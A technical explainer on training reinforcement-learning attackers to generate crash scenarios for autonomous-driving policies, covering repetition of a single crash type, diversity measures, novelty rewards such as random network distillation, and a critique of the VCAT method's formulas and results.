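An attacker can also take a long time to converge, and meanwhile it may repeat a crash that isn't its most effective one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the action worth 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Real attackers estimate the update from sampled episodes, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that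 this version is also sensitive to its starting point and has the same plateaus.

A real attacker makes many decisions per episode and uses a neural network, so the table is a poor guide to how fast it would settle on a single manoeuvre. Training still pushes it towards one in the same way, though, as long as every crash earns the same reward.

### When the attacker learns nothing

Some papers also use "mode collapse" for the sparse-reward problem, in which the attacker causes crashes too rarely to learn from them. With one crash in 10,000 episodes and batches of 100 episodes, 99% of batches contain no crash, and every estimated advantage in them is 0.

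Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO attacker with a sparse reward at a left turn with traffic lights. It caused a crash in 2.2% of episodes, compared with 1.9% for a car placed at random, so it had hardly learned to attack. They describe such failures as mode collapse, but this attacker had not learned a particular crash to repeat.

The crash rate shows whether an attacker is repeating itself or has learned nothing. An attacker that repeats itself has a high crash rate and little variety. One that has learned nothing rarely causes a crash, though its harmless behaviour may vary widely. A dense reward can help it start learning but doesn't prevent repetition, because the attacker can keep earning the reward with the same manoeuvre.

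### What repetition does to the vehicle

Suppose the developer freezes the attacker after 100 updates and retrains the vehicle against it for 1,000 episodes. The vehicle meets about 990 cut-ins and three cases of sudden braking. At its initial crash rates, the cut-ins would cause about 792 crashes and the sudden braking about two. Nearly all the danger it experiences comes from cut-ins, so it learns one evasive response.

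If the vehicle learns to avoid every cut-in and nothing else, its crash rate against this attacker falls from 79.4% to 0.16%. That low rate overstates how well the vehicle is defended, because it still crashes in 60% of cases when a car brakes suddenly.

Training the attacker again exposes the remaining weakness only slowly. If retraining the driving policy cuts the cut-in's crash rate to 10% after the attacker's first 1,000 updates, sudden braking becomes by far the best attack. But the attacker chooses it with a probability of only 0.0006, so each update raises that probability very little. The attacker needs more than 1,700 further updates before it brakes suddenly in half of its episodes, whereas it needed no more than ten to reach that level with the cut-in.

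In experiments with driving policies, Nie and colleagues found that a retrained vehicle tends to perform best against the generator it trained with. The vehicle trained with CAT, for example, had the lowest collision rate in scenarios that CAT generated. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* likewise argues that a vehicle can overfit to particular kinds of collision and remain vulnerable to other dangers.

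### Counting crash types

The simplest check is to sort the crashes by type and count them, as Cai and colleagues did with four types. A developer can easily see from the counts which manoeuvres are missing. But the counts can't distinguish between weaknesses that lead to the same type of crash. A vehicle may hit the car in front because it followed too closely or because it failed to notice that car at all, and both crashes would be counted as rear-end collisions.

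Shares are more useful than raw counts, since an attacker that causes more crashes usually has more of every type. Entropy reduces the shares to one number. If $p_i$ is the share of crashes in type $i$ and there are $k$ types,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \bar{H} = \frac{H}{\log_2 k}$$

The normalised entropy $\bar{H}$ is 0 if all crashes are of one type and 1 if they are spread evenly.

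Consider two attackers that each cause 100 crashes in the same number of episodes. One causes 25 crashes of each of four types, so $H = 4 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2$ bits and $\bar{H} = 1$. The other causes 97 crashes of one type and one of each of the others:

$$H = -0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 = 0.043 + 0.199 = 0.242 \text{ bits}$$

The uneven attacker's normalised entropy is $0.242 / 2 = 0.12$. $2^H$ is the number of equally common crash types that would give the same entropy, which is 4 for the even attacker and about 1.2 for the uneven one. Both attackers have the same crash rate and have caused every type of crash at least once, so neither the crash rate nor a count of the crash types seen would distinguish them.

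Entropy has limits too, because it measures neither how often the attacker causes crashes nor whether the vehicle could have avoided them. An attacker with only four crashes in 10,000 episodes gets a perfect score if each is of a different type. So does an attacker that causes four kinds of unavoidable crash equally often. A developer therefore has to read entropy together with the crash rate and some evidence that the vehicle could have escaped.

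### Comparing and clustering trajectories

A developer can avoid choosing categories by measuring how far apart the paths in two crashes are. Corso and colleagues divide each path into the same number of segments, $n$, take the average position $c^i$ in each segment, and average the distances between corresponding positions:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \right\rVert$$

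This distance needs no labels, but it measures the geometry of a crash rather than its cause. If the same crash happens ten metres further along the road, the distance is 10, even though the vehicle made the same mistake. If two cars follow the same path at different constant speeds, the distance is close to 0, even if one was speeding.

Clustering groups similar crashes automatically. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use it in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* to evaluate INDAGO, a tool that searches for starting conditions in which a learned policy fails. They pool the failures from all the search methods they compare and apply k-means, which assigns each trajectory to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. They increase $k$ only if a standard measure of cluster separation improves by at least 20%. For each search method, they compute coverage, the share of clusters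 in which it found at least one failure, and the entropy of its failures' distribution across clusters.

In one of their tests, a simulated car had to stay on a track, and each search method generated 100 tracks.

| Search method | Failures | Entropy of the tracks | Entropy of the car's trajectories | Coverage of trajectory clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 42 | 97.61% | 12.73% | 70% |
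| Hill climbing | 11 | 83.80% | 86.69% | 100% |

The genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures, on tracks that were very well spread across their clusters, but the car failed in nearly the same way on most of them. Likewise, varied attacks do not guarantee varied failures, so a diversity measure should include the vehicle's behavior as well as the attacker's.

A weakness that none of the compared methods found has no cluster, so even 100% coverage doesn't mean that a method has found every weakness. The clusters also depend on the choice of features and on the rule for choosing $k$, which can merge failures that an engineer would separate.

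*DreamTest* (2026), a more recent testing method, first excludes exact replays of known failures, then checks whether the remaining failures are different behaviours or small variations on the same one.

### Why the spread of a t-SNE plot is not coverage

Cai and colleagues also recorded the vehicle's actions under different attackers and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They took a wider spread of points as a sign that the attacker had provoked more kinds of behaviour and exposed more weaknesses.

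The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is not evidence of how much its points vary. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, and it adjusts what counts as close to the density around each point. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates the effect with two clusters that look about the same size in the plot, although one is ten times as dispersed as the other. A vehicle that makes tiny steering corrections can therefore fill as much of the plot as one that swerves across the road.

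Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that multiplying all the distances in a dataset by the same number, or adding the same constant to all the squared distances, leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots unchanged. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show a point as being extremely far from all the others, and they find that in practice it often draws outliers inside the main clusters. An unusual crash that the attacker caused only once may be such an outlier.

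A t-SNE plot can still help find groups of crashes to inspect, but clustering the original trajectories and reporting each cluster's share of the crashes is a better way to measure diversity.

### Rewarding crashes that differ from earlier ones

Developers can reduce repetition by adding a bonus for the entropy of the attacker's choices. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that the attacker's best policy under this bonus makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{R(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. In the three-manoeuvre example, $\tau = 0.2$ gives the cut-in a probability of 0.72, sudden braking 0.27 and steady driving 0.01. The average crash rate falls from 80% to 74%, but sudden braking remains in the training data. The bonus rewards randomness regardless of what the attacker has yet to learn, so it doesn't specifically encourage the attacker to look for a new kind of crash. The analysis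 is mathematical and involves no vehicle.

Novelty rewards, such as the one in VCAT, pay the attacker for reaching unfamiliar states. Corso and colleagues instead reward a crash for being unlike the crashes already found. Their method, adaptive stress testing, normally gives every failure a reward of 0, so a repeated failure is worth as much as a new one. They replaced that 0 with

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau, \tau_i)$$

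where $\tau$ is the new failure, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_\mu$ are stored failures, $D$ is the distance between paths, and $\gamma$, here a weight and not the discount factor, sets how much difference is worth.

The test had two cars approaching a pedestrian crossing, with one pedestrian on each side of the road. A failure meant the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind. Each version of the search returned 25 failures.

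| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

The normalised entropy over the three types rises from 0 to 0.86. This is clear evidence that the reward helps find more kinds of failure, although it comes from a single traffic situation. The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, because a crash can be of a new kind even if the car could not have avoided it. Corso and colleagues left it to future work to combine this reward with their rules about fault. They did not retrain the cars, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward leads to safer driving.

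Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, report a similar trade-off. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, searches for starting conditions that are both likely to cause a failure and different from those already selected. In a parking task, the original INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures of five distinct kinds, while INDAGO-Nexus found ten failures of seven kinds. In a track-driving task, the median number of kinds rose from 3 to 5.5. Variety did not increase for a walking robot, where both tools found only one or two failures. These results also concern only the search for failures, since Bartlett and colleagues did not retrain any of the three policies.

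### Training one attacker for each type of accident

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains separate attackers for different types of accident. A language model, GPT-4o, describes a type of accident in which the vehicle would be at fault and writes six candidate reward functions for it. The program trains an attacker with each function, and a person watches videos of the results and selects the best. Attackers for different types train in parallel, so a successful one cannot displace the others.

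The reward functions are imperfect. On a simulated highway, one attacker meant to cause crashes during the vehicle's left lane changes did so in 36.67% of runs, while 62.33% produced no useful accident. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to prefer the intended type of accident over the others. With both rewards, the success rate rose to 88.89%.

They compared AED with VDARS, an earlier method that uses one hand-written reward for all its attackers. Against the same learned driving policy, with three attacking cars on the highway, the shares of runs with an accident that was the vehicle's fault were as follows:

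| Type of accident | VDARS | AED |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 58.24% | 88.89% |
| Right lane change | 0% | 12.22% |
| Rear-end collision | 0% | 55.00% |

VDARS found one weakness and missed two others, even though it includes a reward for novel failures. AED was much less successful at a roundabout, where its rates against this policy were 0%, 8.33% and 5.00%.

The diversity comparison favours AED by design. Qiu and colleagues ran each method three times and gave one point for the most common type of accident in the first run. In each later run, the most common new type added its share of that run's accidents, so the maximum score was three. AED aimed each run at a different type of accident, while VDARS used the same reward every time. The result shows that separate targets produce separate kinds of accident, but not that AED would find a type that neither the language model nor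 the person had thought of. The tested driving policies stayed fixed throughout, so AED, too, has only been shown to find more failures.

Variety may not be the best target for retraining. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) directs training towards situations in which the driving policy is uncertain, on the grounds that these are specific weaknesses that undirected diversity can miss. When it divides situations into ten groups by uncertainty, the failure rate varies by a factor of 14.8 across the groups. However, uncertainty would not reveal weaknesses where the policy is confident but wrong.

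Nie and colleagues come closer to showing that variety helps a retrained vehicle. Their vehicle, trained against attacks ranging from mild to severe, completed more of its route than vehicles trained with other methods in every adversarial test set. They credit the wide range of attacks with preventing the vehicle from overfitting to one pattern. But the attacks varied in how aggressive they were, not in the type of crash, and the vehicles were also trained on attacks from different generators.

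## Rewarding the attacker for new situations

Corso and colleagues' reward for dissimilar crashes has no effect until the attacker has caused a crash. A novelty reward applies at every step. The attacker earns it by reaching states unlike those it has already visited, whether or not a crash follows. It can therefore help an attacker that keeps repeating one crash as well as one that has not yet caused any.

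The simplest way to measure novelty is to count how many times the agent has visited each state. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 by the hundredth. Counting works in a small maze but not on a road, where positions and speeds vary continuously, so the attacker almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### How a random network measures novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks, each of which turns a state into a short list of numbers. The target network $g$ has random parameters that never change. Its output means nothing, but it is always the same for the same state. The predictor network $p$ starts from other random parameters, and training adjusts it to match the target's output on the states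 the agent visits. The novelty reward is the squared error between the two:

$$r^{\text{nov}}(s) = \lVert p(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the target's output for some state is (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor's is (0.1, 0.4). The error is $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$. After the agent has visited similar states many times, the predictor's output might be (0.7, −0.2), and the error falls to 0.02.

The method relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. In this test, ordinary training did not make the predictor copy the target network exactly, as a perfect learner could. An exact copy would have no error even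 for states the agent had never visited.

Earlier novelty rewards often used the error in predicting what would happen next. An agent facing a television that shows random static could earn such a reward forever, because no model can predict static. Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart, when they set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next state ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because chance decided whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for plain PPO and 8,152 for RND. RND avoids this problem because the target's output depends only on the state the agent has reached.

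### How the bonus changes a repeated crash

Suppose an attacker earns 1 for a crash plus 0.2 times the novelty reward. A familiar crash with a prediction error of 0.05 scores $1 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1.01$. A new kind of crash with an error of 2.0 scores $1 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 1.4$. As the attacker repeats the new crash, the predictor learns it and the score falls. It is 1.2 when the error is 1.0, and 1.01, the same as for the familiar crash, when the error reaches 0.05.

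The bonus can reverse the preference that caused the repetition in the earlier example, where cut-ins made the vehicle crash 80% of the time and sudden braking 60%. Suppose the attacker receives the bonus whether or not the vehicle crashes. With the same two errors, a cut-in is worth $0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81$ and sudden braking $0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$, so training favours sudden braking. Once the error for sudden braking drops below 1.05, the cut-in is worth more again.

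Most of the bonus may be gone by the time developers freeze the attacker, so the attacker may end up repeating its most reliable kind of crash even if it discovered several during training. A vehicle retrained against only the final attacker would then not encounter the others. Saving copies of the attacker during its training would preserve more of the variety.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading signal as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with the need to initialise the random network properly. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of games running in parallel from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience so that the bonus would not fade before the agent could act on it.

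*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. The analysis assumes the distributions for different states are independent, but a neural network tends to give similar states similar distributions.

A developer can also keep a record of past attacks. *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks With Reward Shaping* (Cai, 2025) describes a method that trains a series of attackers and steers each new one towards attacks missing from the record. It does this using dynamic time warping, a way of comparing sequences that unfold at different speeds. Qiu and colleagues avoid the fading problem because their attackers target fixed types of accident.

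### Novelty as a weapon against trained players

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, used RND to attack trained game-playing agents. They argued that novelty alone is a poor guide for an attacker, because many new states make no difference to the victim. Their attacker therefore trains a surrogate network to estimate the victim's value function, and feeds RND the 256 numbers from that network's last hidden layer instead of the raw state. Ideally, these numbers capture everything that affects the victim's prospects and nothing else.

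They tested the attack on five contests between simulated robots and on the strategy game StarCraft II. The baseline was the method of Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), which raises the attacker's expected reward and lowers the victim's but does not reward novelty. The table lists the attackers' average win rates.

| Game | No novelty reward | Novelty of the raw state | Novelty of the surrogate's features |
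|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker against goalkeeper | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| Runner against blocker | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Adding a reward for novelty in the raw state raised the winning rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and measuring novelty in the surrogate's features instead added another 4.8. More than half of that second gain came from the race. Gong and colleagues measured winning rates over 100 rounds and averaged five training runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The evidence that the surrogate's features help is good for the race, moderate for two other games and absent for the rest.

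Many of these attacks worked by looking strange. For example, the successful blocker lay on the ground, like the one Gleave and colleagues trained. When Gong and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner, the runner avoided defeat in 99% of rounds against the baseline attacker, up from 28%. Against the novelty-seeking attacker, the runner's rate rose only from 18% to 40%, apparently because that attacker relied less on being seen to win.

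Gong and colleagues then retrained each victim against its novelty-seeking attacker, which they kept fixed. The table shows how often each victim avoided defeat before and after retraining.

| Game | Attacker used in retraining | Baseline attacker | Ordinary opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker against goalkeeper | 16% → 51% | 23% → 41% | 48% → 30% |
| Runner against blocker | 18% → 76% | 28% → 49% | 55% → 37% |
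| Sumo, four-legged robots | 89% → 89% | 94% → 96% | 55% → 50% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 58% → 75% | 57% → 56% | 67% → 41% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 70% → 72% | 97% → 96% | 58% → 59% |
| StarCraft II | 3% → 76% | 2% → 79% | 68% → 94% |

Some of the improvement carried over to an attacker the victim had not trained against. But in the three humanoid games, the victim became 18 to 26 points worse against ordinary opponents. If the same happened to a driving policy, it would handle attacks better and normal traffic worse. The clear exception is StarCraft II, where the victim improved against ordinary opponents. In *Curiosity in Adversarial Policy*, the code released with the paper, the retraining script for that game has "mixretrain" in its name. This suggests that the victim also played ordinary opponents during retraining, which may explain the improvement.

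### How VCAT's attacker works

Cai and colleagues adapted this attack to driving in VCAT, where one attacking car meets one vehicle in the simulator highway-env. They meet at three kinds of junction: a crossing without traffic lights, a right turn with lights and a left turn with lights. The vehicle's policy is frozen. In the equations below, "att" stands for the attacker, "veh" for the vehicle and "nov" for novelty.

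The attacker's parameters $\psi$ should make its own expected return high and the vehicle's low:

$$\max_\psi \left( V^{\text{att}}(s) - V^{\text{veh}}(s) \right) \tag{1}$$

The attacker has no access to the vehicle's value function, so a surrogate network learns to estimate it. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate for one state and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next:

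$$\min \left( V^{\text{veh}}(s_t) - \left[ \hat{r}^{\text{veh}}_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^{\text{veh}}(s_{t+1}) \right] \right)^2 \tag{2}$$

Gong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the victim's reward. VCAT uses a guess, $\hat{r}^{\text{veh}}$, which increases when the vehicle reaches its goal and decreases with acceleration and collisions:

$$\hat{r}^{\text{veh}} = w_1\, r_{\text{goal}} - w_2\, r_{\text{acceleration}} - w_3\, r_{\text{collision}} \tag{3}$$

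This means the method can be used on a vehicle whose reward is secret, but the surrogate is only as accurate as the guessed reward. If the vehicle's real reward depends mostly on speed, a state that slows it down badly may look harmless under the surrogate. Cai and colleagues do not give the three weights, and they acknowledge that errors in the guessed reward limit what the surrogate can do alone.

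In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) train a network to imitate the victim's actions, so they don't have to guess a reward for the victim. Their attacker uses this network to forecast what the victim will do.

The surrogate's last hidden layer, $\varphi(s)$, supplies the input to RND:

$$r^{\text{nov}}(s_t) = \lVert p(\varphi(s_t)) - g(\varphi(s_t)) \rVert^2 \tag{4}$$

PPO then updates the attacker. With $\rho_t$ again standing for PPO's probability ratio, here for the attacker's action, the objective is

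$$\max_\psi \mathbb{E}\Big[ \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_t\big) - \min\big(\rho_t A^{\text{veh}}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A^{\text{veh}}_t\big) \Big] \tag{5}$$

where $A_t = A^{\text{att}}_t + \lambda A^{\text{nov}}_t$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of novelty. The training program repeats these steps:

1. Run episodes with the attacker and the frozen vehicle, and store what happens.
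2. Pass each stored state through the surrogate and compute its novelty reward with equation 4.
3. Compute the advantages for the attacker, the vehicle and novelty, each from its own reward and value function.
4. Update the attacker's policy with equation 5.
5. Update the three value functions, including the surrogate.
6. Train the predictor on the new states, which lowers their novelty.

These steps train five networks (the attacker's policy, three value functions and the predictor) and leave the random target network alone.

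Here is one invented step. The attacker edges into the junction without causing a crash, so its own reward and the guessed vehicle reward are both 0. The vehicle's estimated value falls from 5 to 2, the attacker's rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the novelty reward is 2.0 and the novelty value falls from 1.0 to 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.95$:

- $A^{\text{veh}} = 0 + 0.95 \times 2 - 5 = -3.1$
- $A^{\text{att}} = 0 + 0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.175$
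- $A^{\text{nov}} = 2.0 + 0.95 \times 0.8 - 1.0 = 1.76$

Before the policy changes, $\rho_t$ is 1 and the action is worth $0.175 + 0.2 \times 1.76 + 3.1 = 3.63$ to the attacker. The attacker learns that edging forward was a good move long before it causes a crash, which is how the surrogate can make up for a sparse reward. *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of VCAT, confirms that the attacker's own reward is all-or-nothing and lists the values tried for each setting.

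| Setting | Chosen | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty weight $\lambda$ | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.95 | 0.8 to 0.98 |
| Clipping setting $\epsilon$ | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 to 256 |
| Learning rate, attacker's policy | 0.0005 | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Learning rate, attacker's value function | 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Learning rate, surrogate and RND | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

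The surrogate has one hidden layer of 64 units, so RND receives 64 numbers per state. The RND networks have three hidden layers of 128 units.

A novelty weight of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the errors are. In the example, the vehicle's advantage accounts for 85% of the total. If typical errors were ten times larger, novelty would dominate. Burda and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the novelty reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. VCAT's published algorithm has no such step, so a developer who copies the weight to another simulator may get a very different balance. Gong and colleagues used weights between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the game.

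### Two problems in the published formulas

In VCAT's printed algorithm, the line for the novelty advantage uses the vehicle's reward where the novelty reward should be:

$$A^{\text{nov}}_t = r^{\text{veh}}_t + \gamma V^{\text{nov}}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\text{nov}}(s_t)$$

If the program worked this way, and the novelty value function learned from the same reward, $A^{\text{nov}}$ would equal $A^{\text{veh}}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the attacker would then maximise $A^{\text{att}} - 0.8 A^{\text{veh}}$, and novelty would not affect its decisions.

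This is probably a copying error. The matching line in Gong and colleagues' algorithm uses the novelty reward, and VCAT's text describes the novelty reward as part of the advantage. The experiments also support this explanation. At the crossing without traffic lights, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 increased the crash rate from 22.2% to 83.4%, which would be surprising if the change only gave the vehicle's advantage a fifth less weight. The conference version has the same line.

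The other problem is that equation 5, like Gong and colleagues' objective, puts a minus sign in front of PPO's minimum. The result is the larger of the two negated quantities rather than the smaller, which reverses PPO's protection against large policy changes.

Suppose an action harms the vehicle, with $A^{\text{veh}} = -1$, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. Training should make the attacker more likely to take this action, but not too quickly.

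| Ratio $\rho_t$ | Term in equation 5 | Term with PPO's usual caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In the usual form, the gain stops growing once the ratio reaches 1.2. In equation 5 it keeps growing, so the attacker has an incentive to keep changing its policy based on a single batch. Equation 5 also makes the opposite mistake harder to undo. If other samples have pushed the ratio down to 0.5, equation 5 is flat there and provides no gradient to raise it again, whereas the usual form does.

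Gong and colleagues expected that the novelty reward would not harm training because PPO keeps each update small, but this reasoning does not apply to the vehicle's half of the objective. A simple fix is to combine the three advantages into $A^{\text{att}} + \lambda A^{\text{nov}} - A^{\text{veh}}$ and clip the result once. Burda and colleagues also add their advantages together before applying PPO.

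How much this matters in VCAT depends on what the setting of 0.9 means. Read literally, it lets the ratio range from 0.1 to 1.9, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in standard PPO. The two forms give different results only when the ratio is outside the permitted range, which would rarely happen with a range this wide, but clipping would also hardly restrain the attacker. The number may instead be the lower limit, which would give a range of 0.9 to 1.1, the same as Burda and colleagues used, and the sign problem would then arise often. Anyone who reuses VCAT should check the clipping and the novelty line in its released code.

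### Novelty measured with a changing ruler

In Burda and colleagues' version, the target network's output for a given state changes little once training is under way. In VCAT, the state first passes through the surrogate, which is still learning, so the fixed, random target network's input for the same state changes from one update to the next.

In a simple example, the surrogate has a single feature. For a familiar state the feature is 1.0, the target network triples it to 3.0, and the predictor has learned to output 3.0 for inputs near 1. An update to the surrogate then moves the feature to 1.3, so the target's output becomes 3.9. If the predictor still outputs 3.0, the squared error is 0.81, and the attacker earns a bonus for a state it has visited many times. The attacker can also earn little or no bonus for a new state, if the surrogate has not yet learned what distinguishes that state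 from an old one and gives both the same features.

Bui and colleagues analyse a closely related difficulty, in which their imitator learns from the victim's behaviour while that behaviour depends on an attacker that keeps changing. They prove a limit on how much the victim's expected return can change when the attacker's policy changes, so the return settles as the attacker does. The surrogate in VCAT estimates the same kind of return, which suggests that its target should settle too.

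The limit is loose, however. With VCAT's discount factor of 0.95, it is about 22 times the largest absolute value of any state, multiplied by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies differ. Even a divergence of 0.01 gives a limit of 2.2 times that largest value, which rules out very little. The proof is reassuring about the end of training, but novelty rewards have most of their effect earlier.

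Gong and colleagues' attackers did better with the surrogate than with raw states in four of the six games, even though the surrogate's features were changing. This drift therefore need not ruin the method, but it makes the bonus a less reliable measure of what the attacker has tried. Training the surrogate first and freezing it would remove the drift, but the surrogate would then have been trained only on states that the early attacker had visited.

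### New, harmless and well rehearsed

A novelty reward can also draw the attacker towards situations that are new but harmless. Suppose it wanders around the junction for 30 steps, with an error of 0.5 at each step. At a weight of 0.2, it collects $30 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 3$, three times the reward for a crash. If a crash ends the episode, the attacker may learn to avoid crashing so it can keep exploring.

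Burda and colleagues reduced this conflict by letting the novelty return continue past the end of a game, so losing a life did not cut off the reward for later discoveries. VCAT's algorithm does not specify how it treats the end of an episode.

Random traffic can prolong the distraction, because a busy junction with many randomly moving cars can keep producing unfamiliar arrangements for a long time. RND rewards the attacker for this unfamiliarity, not merely for unpredictable outcomes. The problem is probably smaller in VCAT's experiments than it would be in dense traffic, because they involve only two cars and the surrogate's features should filter out some irrelevant variety.

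The deeper difficulty is that RND measures what is new to the attacker. Gong and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both describe novel states as unfamiliar to the vehicle, but the predictor trains only on encounters between the vehicle and this attacker, so its error doesn't reflect the vehicle's earlier training. The vehicle may have practised a certain merge many times, and the attacker will still receive a large bonus the first time it tries one. The attacker may also have visited a state so often that the bonus is gone while the vehicle still handles it badly. A developer with access to the vehicle's training data could train the predictor on that data first, so that a large error would mean the state was new to both. Neither group tries this.

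*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) gives attackers four extra rewards. Two encourage exploration, one by spreading the attacker's visits evenly over the possible states and the other by taking it away from regions it has already explored. The third keeps the attacker's policy different from its past policies. Only the fourth targets weakness directly, by rewarding the attacker for luring the victim into states that are bad for the victim.

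Novelty and danger partly overlap. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had rarely experienced them. Near misses on the road are rare for the same reason, so a novelty reward may lead a driving attacker to them. Each near miss then gives the vehicle a chance to practise escaping.

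RND is less suited to attacks that need a long build-up. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, finishing the first level requires the agent to save two keys for the last two doors rather than use them on easier ones, and Burda and colleagues' agent rarely managed it. They concluded that RND handles short-term decisions well but not plans that depend on coordinated choices over a long time. An attacker at a junction needs to plan only a few seconds ahead, but one that must box the vehicle in on a motorway before braking has to make several moves that bring little reward on their own, and a novelty bonus may fade before the attacker has learned to combine them.

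## What novelty rewards did for the attack and for the vehicle

Cai and colleagues tested VCAT in two stages, both using its three two-car junctions in highway-env. They first measured how often VCAT's attacker made the original vehicle crash, then retrained the vehicle and measured how often it avoided a crash. The attack results are striking, but the retraining results are much harder to interpret because the researchers seldom tested two retrained vehicles against the same attacker.

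### How much novelty helped the attacker

Cai and colleagues compared VCAT with seven other attackers. One was a car placed at random. Another, Learning-to-Collide, used an early, simple policy-gradient method. A third used a normalising flow, a generative network that transforms random noise, to produce traffic situations meant to be both natural and dangerous. The other four used standard reinforcement learning methods: PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. All the learned attackers had the same sparse reward for causing a crash.

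The researchers then removed parts of VCAT to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the resulting crash rates in per cent.

| Attacker | Crossing, no lights | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random car | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |
| Plain PPO | 21.6 ± 2.9 | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 2.2 ± 0.3 |
| PPO with value estimate | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| Value estimate and novelty (VCAT) | 83.4 ± 6.4 | 23.8 ± 3.2 | 46.0 ± 4.7 |

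Estimating the vehicle's value function alone changed the crash rate by only 0.6, −0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Cai and colleagues attribute the small effect to errors in the guessed vehicle reward. Adding the novelty reward then raised the crash rate by 61.2, 16.6 and 42.5 points.

Novelty was not tested without the value estimate, so the table can't show that the estimate is unnecessary. VCAT measures novelty on the surrogate network's features, which may be useful even if the estimate is not, as such features were in some of Gong and colleagues' games. Testing this at a junction would require running VCAT with novelty measured on raw states instead.

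The results are good evidence that novelty helps an attacker get started, but weaker evidence that it stops repetition. At the left turn, plain PPO had no successful attack to repeat. In the researchers' count of four crash types, VCAT had the best average over the three junctions, though it did not lead in every type. But they did not report each type's share as a number, so VCAT's higher crash rate may explain its better average.

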